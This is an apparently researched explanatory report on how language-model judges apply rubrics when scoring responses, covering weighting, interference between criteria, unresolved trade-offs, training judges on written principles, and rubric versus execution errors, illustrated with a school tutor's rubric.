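With implicit aggregation, the judge reads the whole rubric and assigns the overall score itself. Nobody has to choose numerical weights, and the judge can account for how the criteria interact. For instance, it might treat reply A's suggestion as being of little use once the text is finished.

Gunjal and colleagues compared a weighted sum of criterion scores with a single overall rating. They trained one copy of a 7-billion-parameter model on about 20,000 medical prompts and another on a similar number of scientific ones. Stronger models wrote the rubrics from reference answers, averaging 7.5 criteria per prompt, and labelled each criterion as essential, important, optional or a pitfall. In the explicit version, GPT-4o-mini judged each criterion independently, and the team set the weights by hand at 1.0 for essential criteria, 0.7 for important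 ones, 0.3 for optional ones and 0.9 for pitfalls. In the implicit version, GPT-4o-mini read all the criteria and their labels and gave one rating from 1 to 10.

The implicit version produced the best models overall. Its relative gains over training on ratings from a judge with no rubric were up to 31 per cent on HealthBench and 7 per cent on GPQA-Diamond, a multiple-choice science test. The team concluded that fixed weights offer more control and are easier to interpret, but can be brittle and hard to tune.

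This is useful evidence, but it doesn't show that judges generally weigh criteria better than a formula does. The two versions differed in whether the judge saw the criteria together, as well as in whether the judge or a formula combined the results. The team also tried only one set of numerical weights. In a separate test on 1,000 HealthBench prompts, removing the importance labels raised the trained model's score from 37.2 to 38.8 per cent, while keeping only the essential criteria lowered it to 34.9. Having more criteria seems to have mattered more than labelling their importance. GPT-4o-mini also graded the HealthBench answers, so some of the gain may reflect the kind of answer that model tends to score highly.

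The rubrics also differed from a role standard. They listed facts and steps that a good answer to one question should contain, and missing one of many facts usually makes an answer only slightly worse. C2, however, is a prohibition, and a judge may give a fluent text that violates it the same score as one that doesn't. Gunjal and colleagues also tried using the same four generic criteria, such as correctness and concision, for every prompt and got worse results than with specific ones. This may worry a school that wants one short rubric for its tutor, although criteria that general don't describe a role.

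The weighted sum seems the better default for a tutor, even if it reduces quality somewhat. A teacher can see that reply A lost four points on C2 and calculate how the result would change if C2 counted for more. With an implicit mark, the teacher would have to run the judge again, and it might not respond to the change.

### When one criterion changes the verdict on another

A developer can use a weighted sum and still have the judge assess all the criteria in one call. This saves money, but the verdict on one criterion may then depend on the other criteria in the prompt. *Mitigating Rubric Interference in LLM Judges via On-Policy Self-Distillation* calls this rubric interference. A judge without it would give the same verdict on C2 whether C2 was alone in the prompt, first of four or last of ten.

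The researchers tested four open models by comparing verdicts from separate and joint calls, comparing small sets of criteria with larger ones, shuffling the order of the criteria, and adding irrelevant criteria from other conversations. On HealthBench, the strongest model, Qwen3-32B, gave identical verdicts in separate and joint calls for only 36 per cent of the conversations. Repeating a call with a different random seed changed at most 2 per cent of the verdicts, so random variation explains little of the disagreement between separate and joint calls.

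The 36 per cent figure makes the judge look less consistent than it is, because it counts a conversation as inconsistent if even one verdict changes, and the conversations had up to ten criteria each. The two methods agreed on 88.7 per cent of individual verdicts. If each of ten verdicts independently had an 88.7 per cent chance of matching, all ten would match in about 30 per cent of conversations. On a long rubric with equal weights, one changed verdict moves the score by about 0.1, but on the tutor's short rubric a change on C2 moves it by 0.4.

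Criteria interfered with each other more when the judge marked more of them together. On ResearchQA, a set of scientific questions with marks from 0 to 4, Qwen3-32B's joint marks differed from its separate marks by an average of 0.20 when it judged two criteria together and 0.36 when it judged eight. Shuffling the criteria also changed the marks, and Qwen3-14B kept all its marks the same in only 26 per cent of cases.

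Judging criteria together rather than separately can change the individual scores without changing the total. In one example, a student-style exercise asked for a missing term from business ethics, and the response gave a plausible term without a citation. Judging each criterion separately, Qwen3-14B gave 3 out of 5 for comprehension, 3 for factual support and 4 for readability. When it judged them in one call, comprehension rose to 4 and factual support fell to 2, so the total was still 10. The total would have changed if those two criteria had different weights.

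The remedy, called SARA, uses the model's judgments of separate criteria to correct its judgments of all the criteria together. The model first writes a joint evaluation, which a program splits into one analysis per criterion. A slowly updated copy of the model then processes each analysis with only the relevant criterion in its input. Training moves the model's word probabilities in the joint evaluation towards those of the copy. A second objective preserves the verdict format, and without it the models soon stopped producing usable output.

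On ResearchQA, SARA raised the share of fully consistent cases from 22 to 59 per cent for Qwen3-8B and from 25 to 42 per cent for Qwen3-32B. It did not improve Qwen3-32B's consistency on HealthBench. The gains were much smaller when Qwen3-14B reasoned at length before answering, because the reasoning on different criteria was harder for the program to separate.

A consistent judge is not necessarily accurate, as the study's figures show. Before SARA, the two smallest models agreed with GPT-4.1, the reference judge, more often in joint calls than in separate ones. Qwen3-8B agreed 77 per cent of the time in joint calls and 73 per cent in separate ones, but SARA lowered its joint agreement to 73 per cent. The researchers acknowledge that related criteria can provide useful context and that their method does not distinguish this from harmful interference.

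There is still some reason to prefer separate calls. Pan, Lin and colleagues found that judges were more accurate when they assessed one criterion at a time. But their test may favour this method, because they kept only criteria on which four judges had disagreed when reading the full list. Another reason is the halo effect, in which a good overall impression raises the marks on every trait. *LLM Judges as Raters* (2026) found signs of it in 12 language-model judges of student essays. However, none of the judges showed a stronger halo than the more affected of two human raters who marked the same essays on the same scales.

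Scoring criteria separately takes one call per criterion, so the tutor's rubric needs four calls per reply instead of one joint call. With Gunjal and colleagues' average of 7.5 criteria, scoring 16 replies takes 120 calls instead of 16. Rao and Callison-Burch report that the cost grows more slowly than the number of calls, and they reached the same main conclusions with both methods. SARA avoids the extra calls, but its longer evaluations offset part of the saving. Qwen3-8B's average HealthBench evaluation grew from 405 to 611 tokens, the word fragments that models process. With only four criteria, a school can probably afford separate calls, and it could save money by using joint calls for routine checks and separate calls for disputed replies.

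### When the criteria conflict

Even correct verdicts on every criterion may not determine a winner. Replies A and B both pass C3, but B does better on C1 and C2, and A does better on C4. B wins under the tutor's weights, but many rubrics list criteria without weights. To name a winner in those cases, a judge has to add its own view of which criteria matter more.

Pan, Xia and colleagues provide a way to check whether a rubric supports a verdict. Let the weights be zero or more and add up to 1. The difference between the two scores is then

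B − A = w₁ + w₂ − w₄.

If the rubric sets no weights, every such weighting is allowed. The difference is −1 with all the weight on C4 and +1 with all of it divided between C1 and C2. Other weightings can give anything in between, so the rubric doesn't determine a winner. A rubric without weights determines a winner only when every allowed weighting favours the same reply.

A school can narrow the interval without choosing exact weights. Suppose it requires a weight of at least 0.4 for C2 and at most 0.3 for C4. B does worst when w₂ = 0.4 and w₄ = 0.3, with the remaining 0.3 on C3, where the replies are equal. B still leads by 0.1, so it wins under every weighting the school allows. Neither requirement alone would guarantee this. Such a limit is also easier to defend than an exact weight, because the school only has to explain why tone should never count for more than 30 per cent.

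Pan, Xia and colleagues call it silent value completion when a judge picks a winner that the rubric doesn't determine and doesn't state the extra premise needed to justify the choice. The term describes the verdict, not the model's internal reasoning. Their benchmark, TradeoffBench, measures how often this happens. Its tasks are simple, such as saying which of two numbers is larger, and a program can check each response for correctness, completeness, format, brevity and a required word. In 1,345 of the 4,200 response pairs, the criteria conflict, with each response winning on at least one.

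In the first test, the judge received a list showing which response won each criterion, and a rule for choosing, instead of the responses themselves. It could name a winner only if one response was better on some criterion and worse on none. If the criteria favoured different responses, it had to call the result undetermined. The prompt banned weights, priorities and majority votes. Six open models, working without step-by-step reasoning, correctly answered every pair without such a conflict. But they named a winner in 9 to 81 per cent of the conflicts, depending on the model.

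Many of these choices changed when the researchers swapped the labels of the two responses. In all 577 cases where the models stuck to the same response, they chose the one that won more criteria, following the majority rule that the prompt prohibited.

Counting the criteria each reply wins can contradict a role's priorities. Suppose one reply writes the film response but passes C1, C3 and C4, while a second reply coaches and passes only C2 and C3. The first wins two criteria, the second wins one, and they tie on C3, so a majority vote picks the first. Under the tutor's weights, the second wins by 0.7 to 0.6.

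Reasoning almost eliminated these violations. Three models that reasoned before answering broke the rule in 2 of 9,720 judgments on unlabelled lists covering every possible pattern of conflict. In one of those judgments the model overlooked an entry, and in the other it noticed a four-to-one conflict but still chose the majority's winner.

The result was different when judges read the responses themselves and had no rule for handling conflicts. GPT-6.1-sol, a reasoning model from OpenAI, judged 200 conflicting pairs in both orders. With an explicit rule, it never chose an unsupported winner. Without the rule, it chose a winner in 176 of the 400 judgments, and in 119 of those (29.8 per cent of all 400) it did not state the premise behind its choice. The prompt without the rule also allowed an explanation, so the missing rule may not account for the whole difference.

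A reader can't tell which priority decided the result, though choosing a winner is not itself a mistake, since the prompt asked for an overall assessment. GPT-6.1-sol was more open on realistic requests from MultiPref, a collection of human comparisons of AI responses. It stated a premise in 29 of the 36 cases where it picked a winner despite reporting a conflict.

Better reasoning helps a judge follow a rule, but the judge still can't know which priority the rubric's author left out. Two schools could adopt the same four criteria without weights, even though one cares most about independent work and the other cares most about warmth because its students give up when a tutor is cold. Both schools would have the same rubric, so even a judge that reasoned perfectly would have to guess or return no winner. If it guessed well, it would be relying on its own knowledge of what tutors usually value,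 which is the kind of hidden standard that a written rubric should replace.

Declaring priorities lets a judge decide more cases, but those extra decisions may be less reliable. Pan, Xia and colleagues tested this on HUMAINE, a collection of 30,425 comparisons in which people rated pairs of AI systems on four criteria and chose an overall winner. Requiring strict superiority decided 78 per cent of the comparisons. Allowing each criterion a weight between 0.2 and 0.4 decided a further 2.5 per cent. The rule contradicted people's overall choices in 3.9 per cent of these additional decisions, compared with 0.9 per cent of the rest. A school that declares its priorities should therefore check the newly decided cases separately, because a good average can hide their higher rate of disagreement.

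### Whose assessment fills in each criterion

A judge can combine its verdicts by the right rule and still reach the wrong result if the verdicts themselves are wrong. Pan, Xia and colleagues selected 23 MultiPref pairs on which four human raters all saw the same conflict between helpfulness, truthfulness and harmlessness. They told four reasoning judges to declare a pair undetermined whenever the criteria conflicted. GPT-6.1-sol still named a winner in 16 of 45 valid judgments, and another model did so in 25 of 29. In every case, the winner followed correctly from the judge's own verdicts on the three criteria, but those verdicts did not show the conflict that the human raters saw.

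People also disagree about individual criteria. The MultiPref audit measured how much this matters without using a language model. In MultiPref, each rater compares two responses on the three criteria and then gives an overall preference. The researchers applied the rule of strict superiority to each rater's verdicts on the criteria and compared the result with the same rater's overall preference. The two conflicted in 16 of 2,707 cases (0.6 per cent). When the researchers instead used the average of the other three raters' verdicts on the criteria, the number of conflicts rose to 780 (28.8 per cent).

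The difference came from whose assessment filled in the criteria, not from averaging. The rule and the overall preferences were the same throughout, and using the verdicts of just one other rater still produced 29.9 per cent disagreement on a slightly smaller set of cases. The halo effect may explain part of the difference. A rater who already prefers one response may mark it higher on every criterion, which would make the rater's own verdicts fit the overall preference unusually well.

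The tutor's rubric has the same problem. A teacher and a student may agree that C2 should carry the most weight, yet disagree about whether a detailed outline counts as text ready to submit. So the school must decide whose reading of each criterion the judge should reproduce. If it chooses the teachers' reading, teachers need to mark a sample of replies on C1 to C4 separately, because a judge can pick the same overall winners as the teachers while reading C2 quite differently.

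## How are judges trained to follow a standard they have not seen?

Teachers' marks can show how a judge reads C2, but few schools could mark enough replies to train their own judge, and the next school may write a different rubric. Developers have therefore tried to train a single judge to apply any standard it is given, including standards missing from its training data.

### Why one label per pair is not enough

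Ordinary preference data cannot teach a judge to follow an unseen standard, because each pair of responses carries only one label. Suppose a developer adds the tutor's rubric to every item in a large set of tutoring comparisons. The judge might learn to pick coaching replies by applying the rubric, or to ignore the rubric and pick replies that contain questions. Both habits predict the labels equally well, so the training doesn't favour either.

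Training a judge on many different rubrics doesn't help if the same response would win without them. Prometheus 2 is the successor to Prometheus, one of the first open models built to grade text with customised rubrics. Pitis and colleagues tested Prometheus 2 on Preference Bench, 1,998 comparisons that each come with a written criterion and resemble the model's training data. It agreed with the label in 95.1 per cent of cases with the criterion and 95.0 per cent without it. When they then told the model that they were looking for bad examples and that poor responses should get higher ratings, it still chose the original winner 71.1 per cent of the time. Other judges may be no better, since *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026) reports that reversing medical criteria reversed only 16.8 or 32.2 per cent of verdicts, depending on which model had written the responses.

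The remedy is to rank the same responses in opposite orders under different standards. Suppose the data contain the two film replies twice, once with the tutor's rubric and the coaching reply as winner, and once with the copy editor's rubric and the finished text as winner. A judge that ignores the rubric has to give the coaching reply the same probability of winning, p, both times. Its total loss, the penalty that training tries to reduce, is

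−ln p − ln(1 − p).

If the judge doesn't read the rubric, its loss is lowest at p = 0.5, when it is only guessing. Reading the rubric lets it use a high p for the tutor and a low p for the editor, which brings the loss close to zero.

Pitis and colleagues built their reversal dataset on this principle. Without the criterion, every model they tested scored about 50 per cent. With it, Prometheus 2 scored 79.9 per cent, so it had learned to use criteria to some extent. GPT-4 Turbo scored 90.1 per cent, and the reward model that the team trained on reversals scored 98.5 per cent. Reversal training also made the model more responsive to the request for bad examples. On Preference Bench, a judge that fully followed that request would choose the original winner close to 0 per cent of the time. The starting model chose it 50.5 per cent of the time, and the trained model 29.3 per cent.

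Another approach is to have people label responses separately on each criterion. *Multi-Crit* (Xiong, Ge and colleagues, 2025) contains such labels for 425 questions about images. For 315 of them, at least two criteria favoured different responses. Fine-tuning judges on single overall preferences made them better at checking responses against the image, but not at judging them by separate criteria.

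In *RLBFF*, Wang, Zeng and colleagues at the chipmaker Nvidia (2025) extracted labels for individual criteria from existing written human feedback. A language model turned each comment into yes-or-no findings. For example, a comment that praises corrected code but asks for inline comments becomes a yes for one principle and a no for another. The team kept only principles that other annotators had also raised, which left 1,414 distinct ones, and trained reward models to predict whether a response satisfies a named principle. Since one response can satisfy some principles and fail others, the model has to read the principle. However, more than half of these principles are single words such as "clarity", which is far less than a school would write about its tutor.

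### RewardAnything

In *RewardAnything*, Yu, Zeng and colleagues (2025) trained a judge on longer principles and built a benchmark, RABench, to test it on new ones. They wrote 200 principles in five categories: content, logic, structure, style and tone. Examples include preferring concise language without jargon and preferring an encouraging tone. They used 150 principles for training and kept 50 for the benchmark.

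To make the benchmark, the team paired each principle with prompts about chat, coding, mathematics and safety. Ten language models answered each prompt while trying to follow the principle. Four strong models (Claude 3.7 Sonnet, GPT-4.1, DeepSeek-V3 and Gemini 2.5 Pro) then scored the answers from 1 to 5 and ranked them. An algorithm searched for the longest part of any one model's ranking that enough of the four models (for instance, three) supported. It placed the remaining answers after that part, in the same model's order.

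Two people checked whether each ranking reflected its principle, and the team kept only the rankings that both accepted. The checkers agreed 89 per cent of the time, with a Cohen's kappa of 0.57, where 0 means chance agreement and 1 means perfect agreement. These figures imply that they would have agreed about 74 per cent of the time by chance, because both accepted most rankings. People may also accept a ranking that they wouldn't have produced themselves. The final benchmark has 1,002 rankings, equivalent to 31,806 pairs. The training set has about 4,000 ranked lists, and nobody checked those by hand.

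The judge began as the open model Qwen3-8B. During training, it wrote 20 evaluations of each list, each with reasoning, a score for every response and a ranking. Reinforcement learning then made the evaluations with above-average rewards more likely. The reward was

0.15 × format + 0.85 × accuracy.

The format part checks for things such as valid JSON, a score for every response and a ranking that matches the scores. The accuracy part compares the evaluation with the four models' consensus and penalises large mistakes more than small ones. If the consensus scores are 5, 2 and 1, an evaluation loses more for swapping the first two responses than for swapping the last two. Scores that are nearly right get partial credit.

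The table shows how often different judges ordered a pair of RABench responses correctly.

| Judge | Pairwise accuracy (%) |
|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 82.5 |
| RewardAnything | 81.9 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 80.7 |
| FsfairX, a scalar reward model | 71.4 |
| Qwen3-8B before this training | 71.3 |
| RewardAnything, principles removed from training and testing | 67.4 |
| RewardAnything, supervised fine-tuning instead of reinforcement learning | 62.3 |

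RewardAnything has only 8 billion parameters but nearly matches GPT-4.1 on unfamiliar principles. This is a strong result, especially since GPT-4.1 helped make the test labels. But the same four models that made those labels also labelled RewardAnything's training data, so it may have learned to interpret principles as those models do, which is not necessarily how the people who write the principles would.

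RABench is also a weaker test of whether a judge follows a principle than a reversal dataset is. The ten models wrote new answers for each principle, so the benchmark does not rank the same answers in opposite orders. A judge that was never shown a principle still scored 67.4 per cent, more than halfway from guessing to RewardAnything's score. In many pairs, therefore, one answer must be better for reasons that don't depend on the principle.

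Supervised fine-tuning, in which the model copies example evaluations, made the judge worse. Yu and colleagues attribute this to memorisation, and note that the method resembles the one used for SALMON, which introduced "instructable" reward models in 2023. SALMON's developers released neither the reward model nor its training data, so others could not easily test how well it handled new instructions. When Yu's team had the trained judge, RewardAnything, score responses without first writing out its reasoning, its accuracy fell to 73.9 per cent.

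The team also tested the judge on RM-Bench, an existing benchmark in which some wrong answers are longer and better formatted than the right ones. They gave the judge a principle that put factual accuracy above presentation, and reported a record score of 86.4 per cent. Wang and colleagues point out that this figure averages over samples instead of over the benchmark's four domains. The domain average is 83.1 per cent, which is not a record because RM-R1 scored 83.9. It is still a good score for a model much smaller than RM-R1, which has 32 billion parameters.

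The wording of the principle made a large difference. On the hardest part of RM-Bench, the judge scored 82.5 per cent when instructed to consider only correctness, and notably less when instructed to weigh length and correctness equally. The principle "Good responses should be accurate and detailed" produced worse results than the vague "Good responses are preferred". Yu and colleagues conclude that listing goals without saying how they interact can confuse a judge. But the hardest items pair short correct answers with detailed wrong ones, so a judge that followed the instruction to reward detail would also lose points. Either explanation gives a school another reason to state its priorities.

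### Using a written principle to train a model

In a case study, Yu and colleagues used the judge to train another copy of Qwen3-8B. They wrote one principle with several goals: refuse harmful requests, avoid refusing harmless ones, and make refusals gentle, with an alternative where possible. They collected 2,000 prompts without preference labels, and the judge's scores were the only reward. For comparison, they trained a second copy the same way but took the reward from Skywork, a scalar reward model that does well on safety benchmarks.

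The copy trained with the principle refused slightly fewer harmless requests than either the original model or the Skywork copy. It still refused most harmful requests, and more of its refusals were warm and offered alternatives. GPT-4.1 also preferred this copy's general writing to that of the other two.

This is close to what a school would want to do with a tutor's rubric, and it required no new annotation. But the team did not train another copy under a contrasting principle, such as one that asks for blunt refusals, or use the untrained Qwen3-8B as a judge with the same principle. The case study therefore shows that the whole procedure worked for one set of goals, but not how much of the effect came from the written principle rather than the judge's general preferences.

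### Judges that write their own principles

DeepSeek-GRM, a judge from the AI company DeepSeek, writes principles for each request before it scores the responses. Liu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Inference-Time Scaling for Generalist Reward Modeling*, first checked whether principles help. They had GPT-4o write principles and score responses four times for each item, and kept the principles that led to the correct result. The table gives accuracy on difficult chat comparisons and on IFEval, a test of following precise instructions.

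| Judge and principles | Chat (%) | IFEval (%) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, none | 76.1 | 56.0 |
| GPT-4o, self-generated | 75.9 | 55.6 |
| GPT-4o, filtered | 77.8 | 57.5 |
| Gemma-2-27B, none | 59.1 | 56.1 |
| Gemma-2-27B, self-generated | 64.0 | 55.8 |
| Gemma-2-27B, filtered | 68.0 | 57.3 |

Self-generated principles helped only Gemma on chat, while filtered ones helped in every case. The filter used the correct answers, though, so these gains are closer to an upper limit than to what a judge could achieve in practice. An irrelevant principle also passes the filter if it happens to favour the right response.

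The team then trained Gemma-2-27B to write better principles. In the first stage, the team removed sampled evaluations with the wrong result and questions that the model always got right, then trained the model to imitate the remaining evaluations. In the second stage, reinforcement learning gave the model a reward of 1 when it scored the best response highest and −1 otherwise. The resulting judge averaged 69.9 per cent on four sets of reward-model tests, compared with 67.5 for a version that wrote no principles. Adding up the scores from 32 evaluations, each with its own principles, raised the average to 71.0, or to 72.8 when another model first removed the weaker half of the evaluations.

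This method suits a developer who has no standard and wants good general judgments, but not a school that already has a standard. Given the student's notes about the film, such a judge might write principles about completeness and fluency, and then correctly find that the finished text is better by those principles. A teacher could inspect the principles only after the judge had chosen them, and with 32 evaluations per reply, would have 32 lists to read. Wang and colleagues similarly object that users of such judges cannot substitute their own principles.

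### Supervising the verdict on each criterion

The rewards for DeepSeek-GRM depend only on the final result, so a judge can earn them despite poor verdicts on individual criteria, as long as the right response scores highest. Two projects from 2026 supervise those verdicts directly.

In *Reinforcement Learning with Robust Rubric Rewards*, researchers at Huawei had several stronger models apply a rubric to each response, and took the median credit for each criterion as the correct verdict. If three models award 0, 1 and 1, the median is 1, so one model's mistake has no effect. The training set had 18,251 responses to questions about images, with 58,224 verdicts. For about 61 per cent of the criteria, the judge only had to extract a value, such as a time or an option letter, and a program checked it. The judge decided the credit itself for the rest. The training rewarded valid output and correct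 verdicts but not the written reasoning.

Before training, the judge graded 71.7 per cent of criteria correctly on 1,000 held-out responses. Supervised fine-tuning raised this to 94.3 per cent, and reinforcement learning, which the researchers tested as an alternative, raised it to 95.0. On the criteria that required judgment, the judge assigned credit correctly 77.0 per cent of the time before training, 91.4 per cent after supervised fine-tuning and 93.1 per cent after reinforcement learning. Supervised fine-tuning therefore worked nearly as well as reinforcement learning, although it had failed for RewardAnything. One likely reason is that the test rubrics closely resembled the training rubrics, whereas RABench uses new principles.

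"Correct" here means agreement with the stronger models, so the figures would not count any error that most of those models share. The judge was also less reliable on unusual responses. The researchers designed 250 responses to fool it, and it gave undeserved credit in 18.0 per cent of these checks. The rate rose to 22.4 per cent when the judge could see the image and the reference answers, probably because it filled in answers that the response didn't contain. A school that gives its judge a model answer to the film assignment could have the same problem.

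In *Making Evaluation Explicit Is Not Enough*, Chen, Zhao and colleagues (2026) supervise choosing the criteria and judging by them separately. Their judge, STEP-GRM, compares two responses by writing a rubric, naming a winner or a tie on each criterion, and then choosing an overall winner. A large model first annotated about 109,000 preference pairs in this format. The team used 20,000 of them to teach the judge the format and 5,000 of moderate difficulty for reinforcement learning.

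To supervise the criteria, the team scored each word of the judge's evaluation twice, once with a good reference rubric in the input and once without. Training reinforced the words that the reference rubric made more likely. To supervise the verdicts, the team trained a second model, the probe, on 10,000 other pairs of responses. The probe's input is the two responses and a single criterion, without the judge's other verdicts or its overall choice. The judge earns a reward for each verdict that matches the probe's and for choosing the right winner. A judge that picks a winner and then favors it on every criterion loses reward wherever its verdict differs from the probe's.

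The team compared the results with people's written feedback on a separate set of responses. Another language model extracted the criteria and verdicts from that feedback and matched them with the results.

| Training | Correct winner (%) | Match with people's criteria (%) | Correct verdicts on matched criteria (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Format only | 72.8 | 30.2 | 58.6 |
| Reward for the winner only | 74.9 | 27.4 | 54.3 |
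| STEP-GRM without the probe | 75.6 | 32.5 | 56.5 |
| STEP-GRM without reference rubrics | 76.2 | 28.8 | 63.4 |
| STEP-GRM | 76.7 | 35.3 | 65.8 |

Rewarding the judge only for choosing the right winner made it better at choosing winners but worse at explaining its choices. In an audit of a tutor, rising accuracy could therefore hide worsening verdicts on C1 to C4. Each kind of supervision mainly improved the step it was meant for. After the full training, about a third of the verdicts on matched criteria were still wrong.

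The gains in overall accuracy were smaller. Averaged over RewardBench and RM-Bench, the 4-billion-parameter version scored 79.7 per cent, compared with 78.3 when only the winner earned a reward. It scored 78.6 without the probe and 78.9 without the reference rubrics. Replacing the trained 4-billion-parameter probe with an untrained 32-billion-parameter one lowered the score to 78.9, so the probe's specific training mattered more than its size. Chen and colleagues also used the 8-billion-parameter judge to train a small chat model, which had an average win rate of 48.8 per cent on two benchmarks, compared with 47.1 for a copy trained with Skywork.

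In use, STEP-GRM writes its own rubric, so these results do not show that it would follow a school's rubric. The probe is closer to what a school needs, because it reads a criterion from someone else and judges by it alone, but the probe runs only during training.

### From principles to roles

None of these projects gave its judge a role's standard. RewardAnything's principles describe qualities of a text, whereas a role's standard also covers what the assistant may do, for whom and when. A judge can't apply C2 by looking at style, because the same paragraph may be acceptable in a private diary but not in an assignment.

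A principle about tone can omit necessary prohibitions, as an example from Yu and colleagues shows. The principle asks for gentle teasing, and the user asks for the perfect strategy for stealing a PlayStation. The judge, RewardAnything, gave a serious refusal 1 out of 5. It gave 2 to a response that opened playfully and then listed tools for the job, although its reasoning criticised that response for encouraging theft. It then ranked the refusal higher, contradicting its own scores. Training on those scores would favour the worse response. Almost any role's standard would forbid that response, so a judge for roles has to apply prohibitions as well as style preferences.

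A role's standard also has to cover many requests its author did not foresee. In the closest test of this, Pitis and colleagues replaced the criterion for each request with a single user profile that applied to all of them. Their trained model averaged 80.3 per cent across five profiles, down from 98.5 per cent with specific criteria. The labels were less certain here, since GPT-4 Turbo produced them and its own scores for the responses matched them only 73.8 per cent of the time. Still, the drop suggests that it is harder for a judge to work out what a general description implies for a particular request than to apply a criterion written for that request.

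A direct test for roles would combine these methods. Tutors and copy editors would each rank the same replies to the same requests, and developers would train a judge on those rankings and on rankings from several more roles. They would then test it on a role absent from the training data, such as clinical assistant, using replies that different roles rank in opposite orders. They could also change one line of a familiar rubric. If the school's rubric for the tutor now allowed the assistant to write out the film response for a student who dictates it, the judge should favour the written text for that student and the coaching reply for everyone else. A judge that chose the coaching reply in both cases would be relying on what it had learned about tutors instead of the revised rubric.

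## When does a judge ignore or misread its rubric?

Suppose a school finds that its tutor keeps writing film responses for students, and that the judge keeps giving those responses high scores. The school may have left C2, the rule against text ready to submit, out of the rubric. In that case the judge applied the rubric correctly, and the rubric needs rewriting. If C2 was in the rubric and the judge passed the finished texts anyway, the judge made an execution error, and the school needs a different judge or a different way of using it. The scores alone don't show which fault occurred.

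### One judge, three rubrics

In *RubricBench*, Zhang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) separated the two faults by changing the rubric but not the judge. They took 1,147 pairs of responses with known human preferences from existing benchmarks on chat, coding, science, instruction following and safety. They kept hard pairs, such as those where the worse response was at least 1.5 times as long, better formatted or more confident. For each request, two annotators independently wrote yes-or-no criteria without seeing the responses, so they could not tailor the criteria to the preferred one. A senior reviewer then merged their lists.

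Each judge then picked the better response with no rubric, with a rubric it had written, and with the human rubric. The table shows how often it agreed with the human preference.

| Judge | No rubric (%) | Own rubric (%) | Human rubric (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-v3.2 | 38.8 | 57.8 | 84.9 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 40.2 | 46.7 | 73.4 |
| GPT-5.1 | 51.5 | 54.6 | 82.9 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 52.0 | 56.4 | 84.7 |
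| Gemini-3-Flash | 56.4 | 58.0 | 85.3 |
| Qwen3.5-Plus | 56.9 | 59.3 | 84.2 |
| Gemini-3-Pro | 57.3 | 60.4 | 82.5 |

DeepSeek-v3.2 picked the wrong response in 42.2 per cent of pairs when it used its own rubric and 15.1 per cent when it used the human one, so nearly two-thirds of its errors came from the rubric rather than from how it applied it. The other judges' accuracy rose by 22 to 28 percentage points with the human rubric. Two of them did worse than chance without a rubric, because the team had chosen pairs in which length and polish favour the wrong response. On ordinary requests, judges would make fewer errors and the gap between the two rubrics would probably be smaller.

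The gap was widest on safety. DeepSeek-v3.2 chose correctly in 31.3 per cent of the safety pairs with its own rubric and 95.0 per cent with the human one. There were only about 80 such pairs, but the difference is too large to be due to chance. The human rubrics stated when a response should refuse, which the judges' own rubrics seldom did.

One example in the paper resembles the tutor's situation. A user asks what the savings will be on "120000 for 30 year" without giving an interest rate. The human-written rubric rewards asking for the rate. The model-written rubric checks the arithmetic, so it favours a response that assumes 3 per cent and calculates a total. The coaching reply to the film student also answers a request with a question, and a judge that writes its own rubric might penalise it for the same reason.

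Sampling more of its own rubrics didn't help GPT-4o-mini, which was right 48.0 per cent of the time with 4 rubrics and 46.8 per cent with 32. By contrast, Gemini-3-Flash reached 75.4 per cent with two human criteria drawn at random from the full list, and 85.3 per cent with eight. This is encouraging for a school whose rubric has only four criteria.

### Rubrics that are too strict

A faulty rubric can also reject good work. In *Rubrics Carry the Standard*, Asgari, Ying and colleagues (2026) had three Anthropic models (Claude Haiku 5.5, Sonnet 5.5 and Opus 5.5) judge 72 security reports on simulated cloud systems. The team had planted the security problems, so it knew that 24 reports were correct and 48 were flawed. A report passed only if it met every criterion.

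The judges passed 96 to 100 per cent of the correct reports when they used six handwritten criteria per system, but 0 to 4 per cent when they used twelve criteria written by Opus. Nearly all the criteria that correct reports failed required something the task didn't, such as advice on fixing the problem. Changing the rubric moved the pass rate by more than 90 points, compared with about 4 points for changing the judge.

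With no criteria, every judge passed every correct report. But the judges also passed 75 to 100 per cent of the reports that had missed a planted problem, because nothing told them to check for completeness. A tutor's rubric without C2 would have the same weakness.

Judges from a single developer may be unusually alike. In *ComplexIF* (2026), a benchmark of conversations with many simultaneous instructions, three judges graded the same responses. Claude Opus 4.6 passed 68.1 per cent of the tasks, GPT-OSS-120B 64.3 per cent and GPT-5.5 61.2 per cent. The 7-point gap between the highest and lowest pass rates is still small compared with the effect of a bad rubric.

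When a reply must pass every criterion, small faults in the criteria add up. If each of ten criteria wrongly fails 5 per cent of good replies, and the errors are independent, only about 60 per cent of good replies pass all ten (0.95¹⁰), even though no single criterion would look wrong to somebody reading the list.

Asgari and colleagues offer a way to find which criteria cause a rubric to reject good replies. For each such reply, they divide one unit of blame equally among the criteria it failed. If a coaching reply that teachers approve of fails C1 and C4, each criterion gets half a unit. A criterion that gets a lot of blame over many replies is either wrong or misread, and a teacher can usually tell which by reading it next to the replies that failed it.

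### Misapplying a correct rubric

Even with human rubrics, the RubricBench judges chose wrongly in 15 to 18 per cent of pairs, except for GPT-4o-mini, which did so in 27 per cent. Reasonable people would probably disagree about some of these pairs. Zhang and colleagues attribute other wrong choices to execution errors, which they sort into four kinds and illustrate with one case each.

A judge may treat a binding rule as one consideration among several. For a request about spacing planets in a program, the rubric required a complete replacement for one function. One response supplied the whole function and the other only a patch. The judge wrote that the patch failed the requirement but chose it because its explanation was better.

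A judge may also change how much weight each criterion gets. One rubric required a real National Football League (NFL) quarterback and a screenplay format. Response A was a screenplay about an invented player. Response B named a real player but placed him in college football, and it wasn't a screenplay. The judge found that both failed the requirement for a real NFL player, counted the criteria each had met, and chose A because it met four out of five. The models in TradeoffBench also tended to count criteria.

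When two responses satisfy a rubric equally well, a judge may break the tie with a criterion of its own. In one case, two answers to a question about hydration met every criterion, and the judge chose the one it rated as more consistent with "healthy hydration practices", which the rubric didn't mention.

Finally, judges tend not to reject both responses. In one case, a user asked for a program to convert every possible query from one database language to another, which isn't realistic. The rubric implied that a good response would supply working code for a limited set of queries. One response didn't compile. The other compiled but had only comments where the conversion code should have been, and the judge chose it because it compiled.

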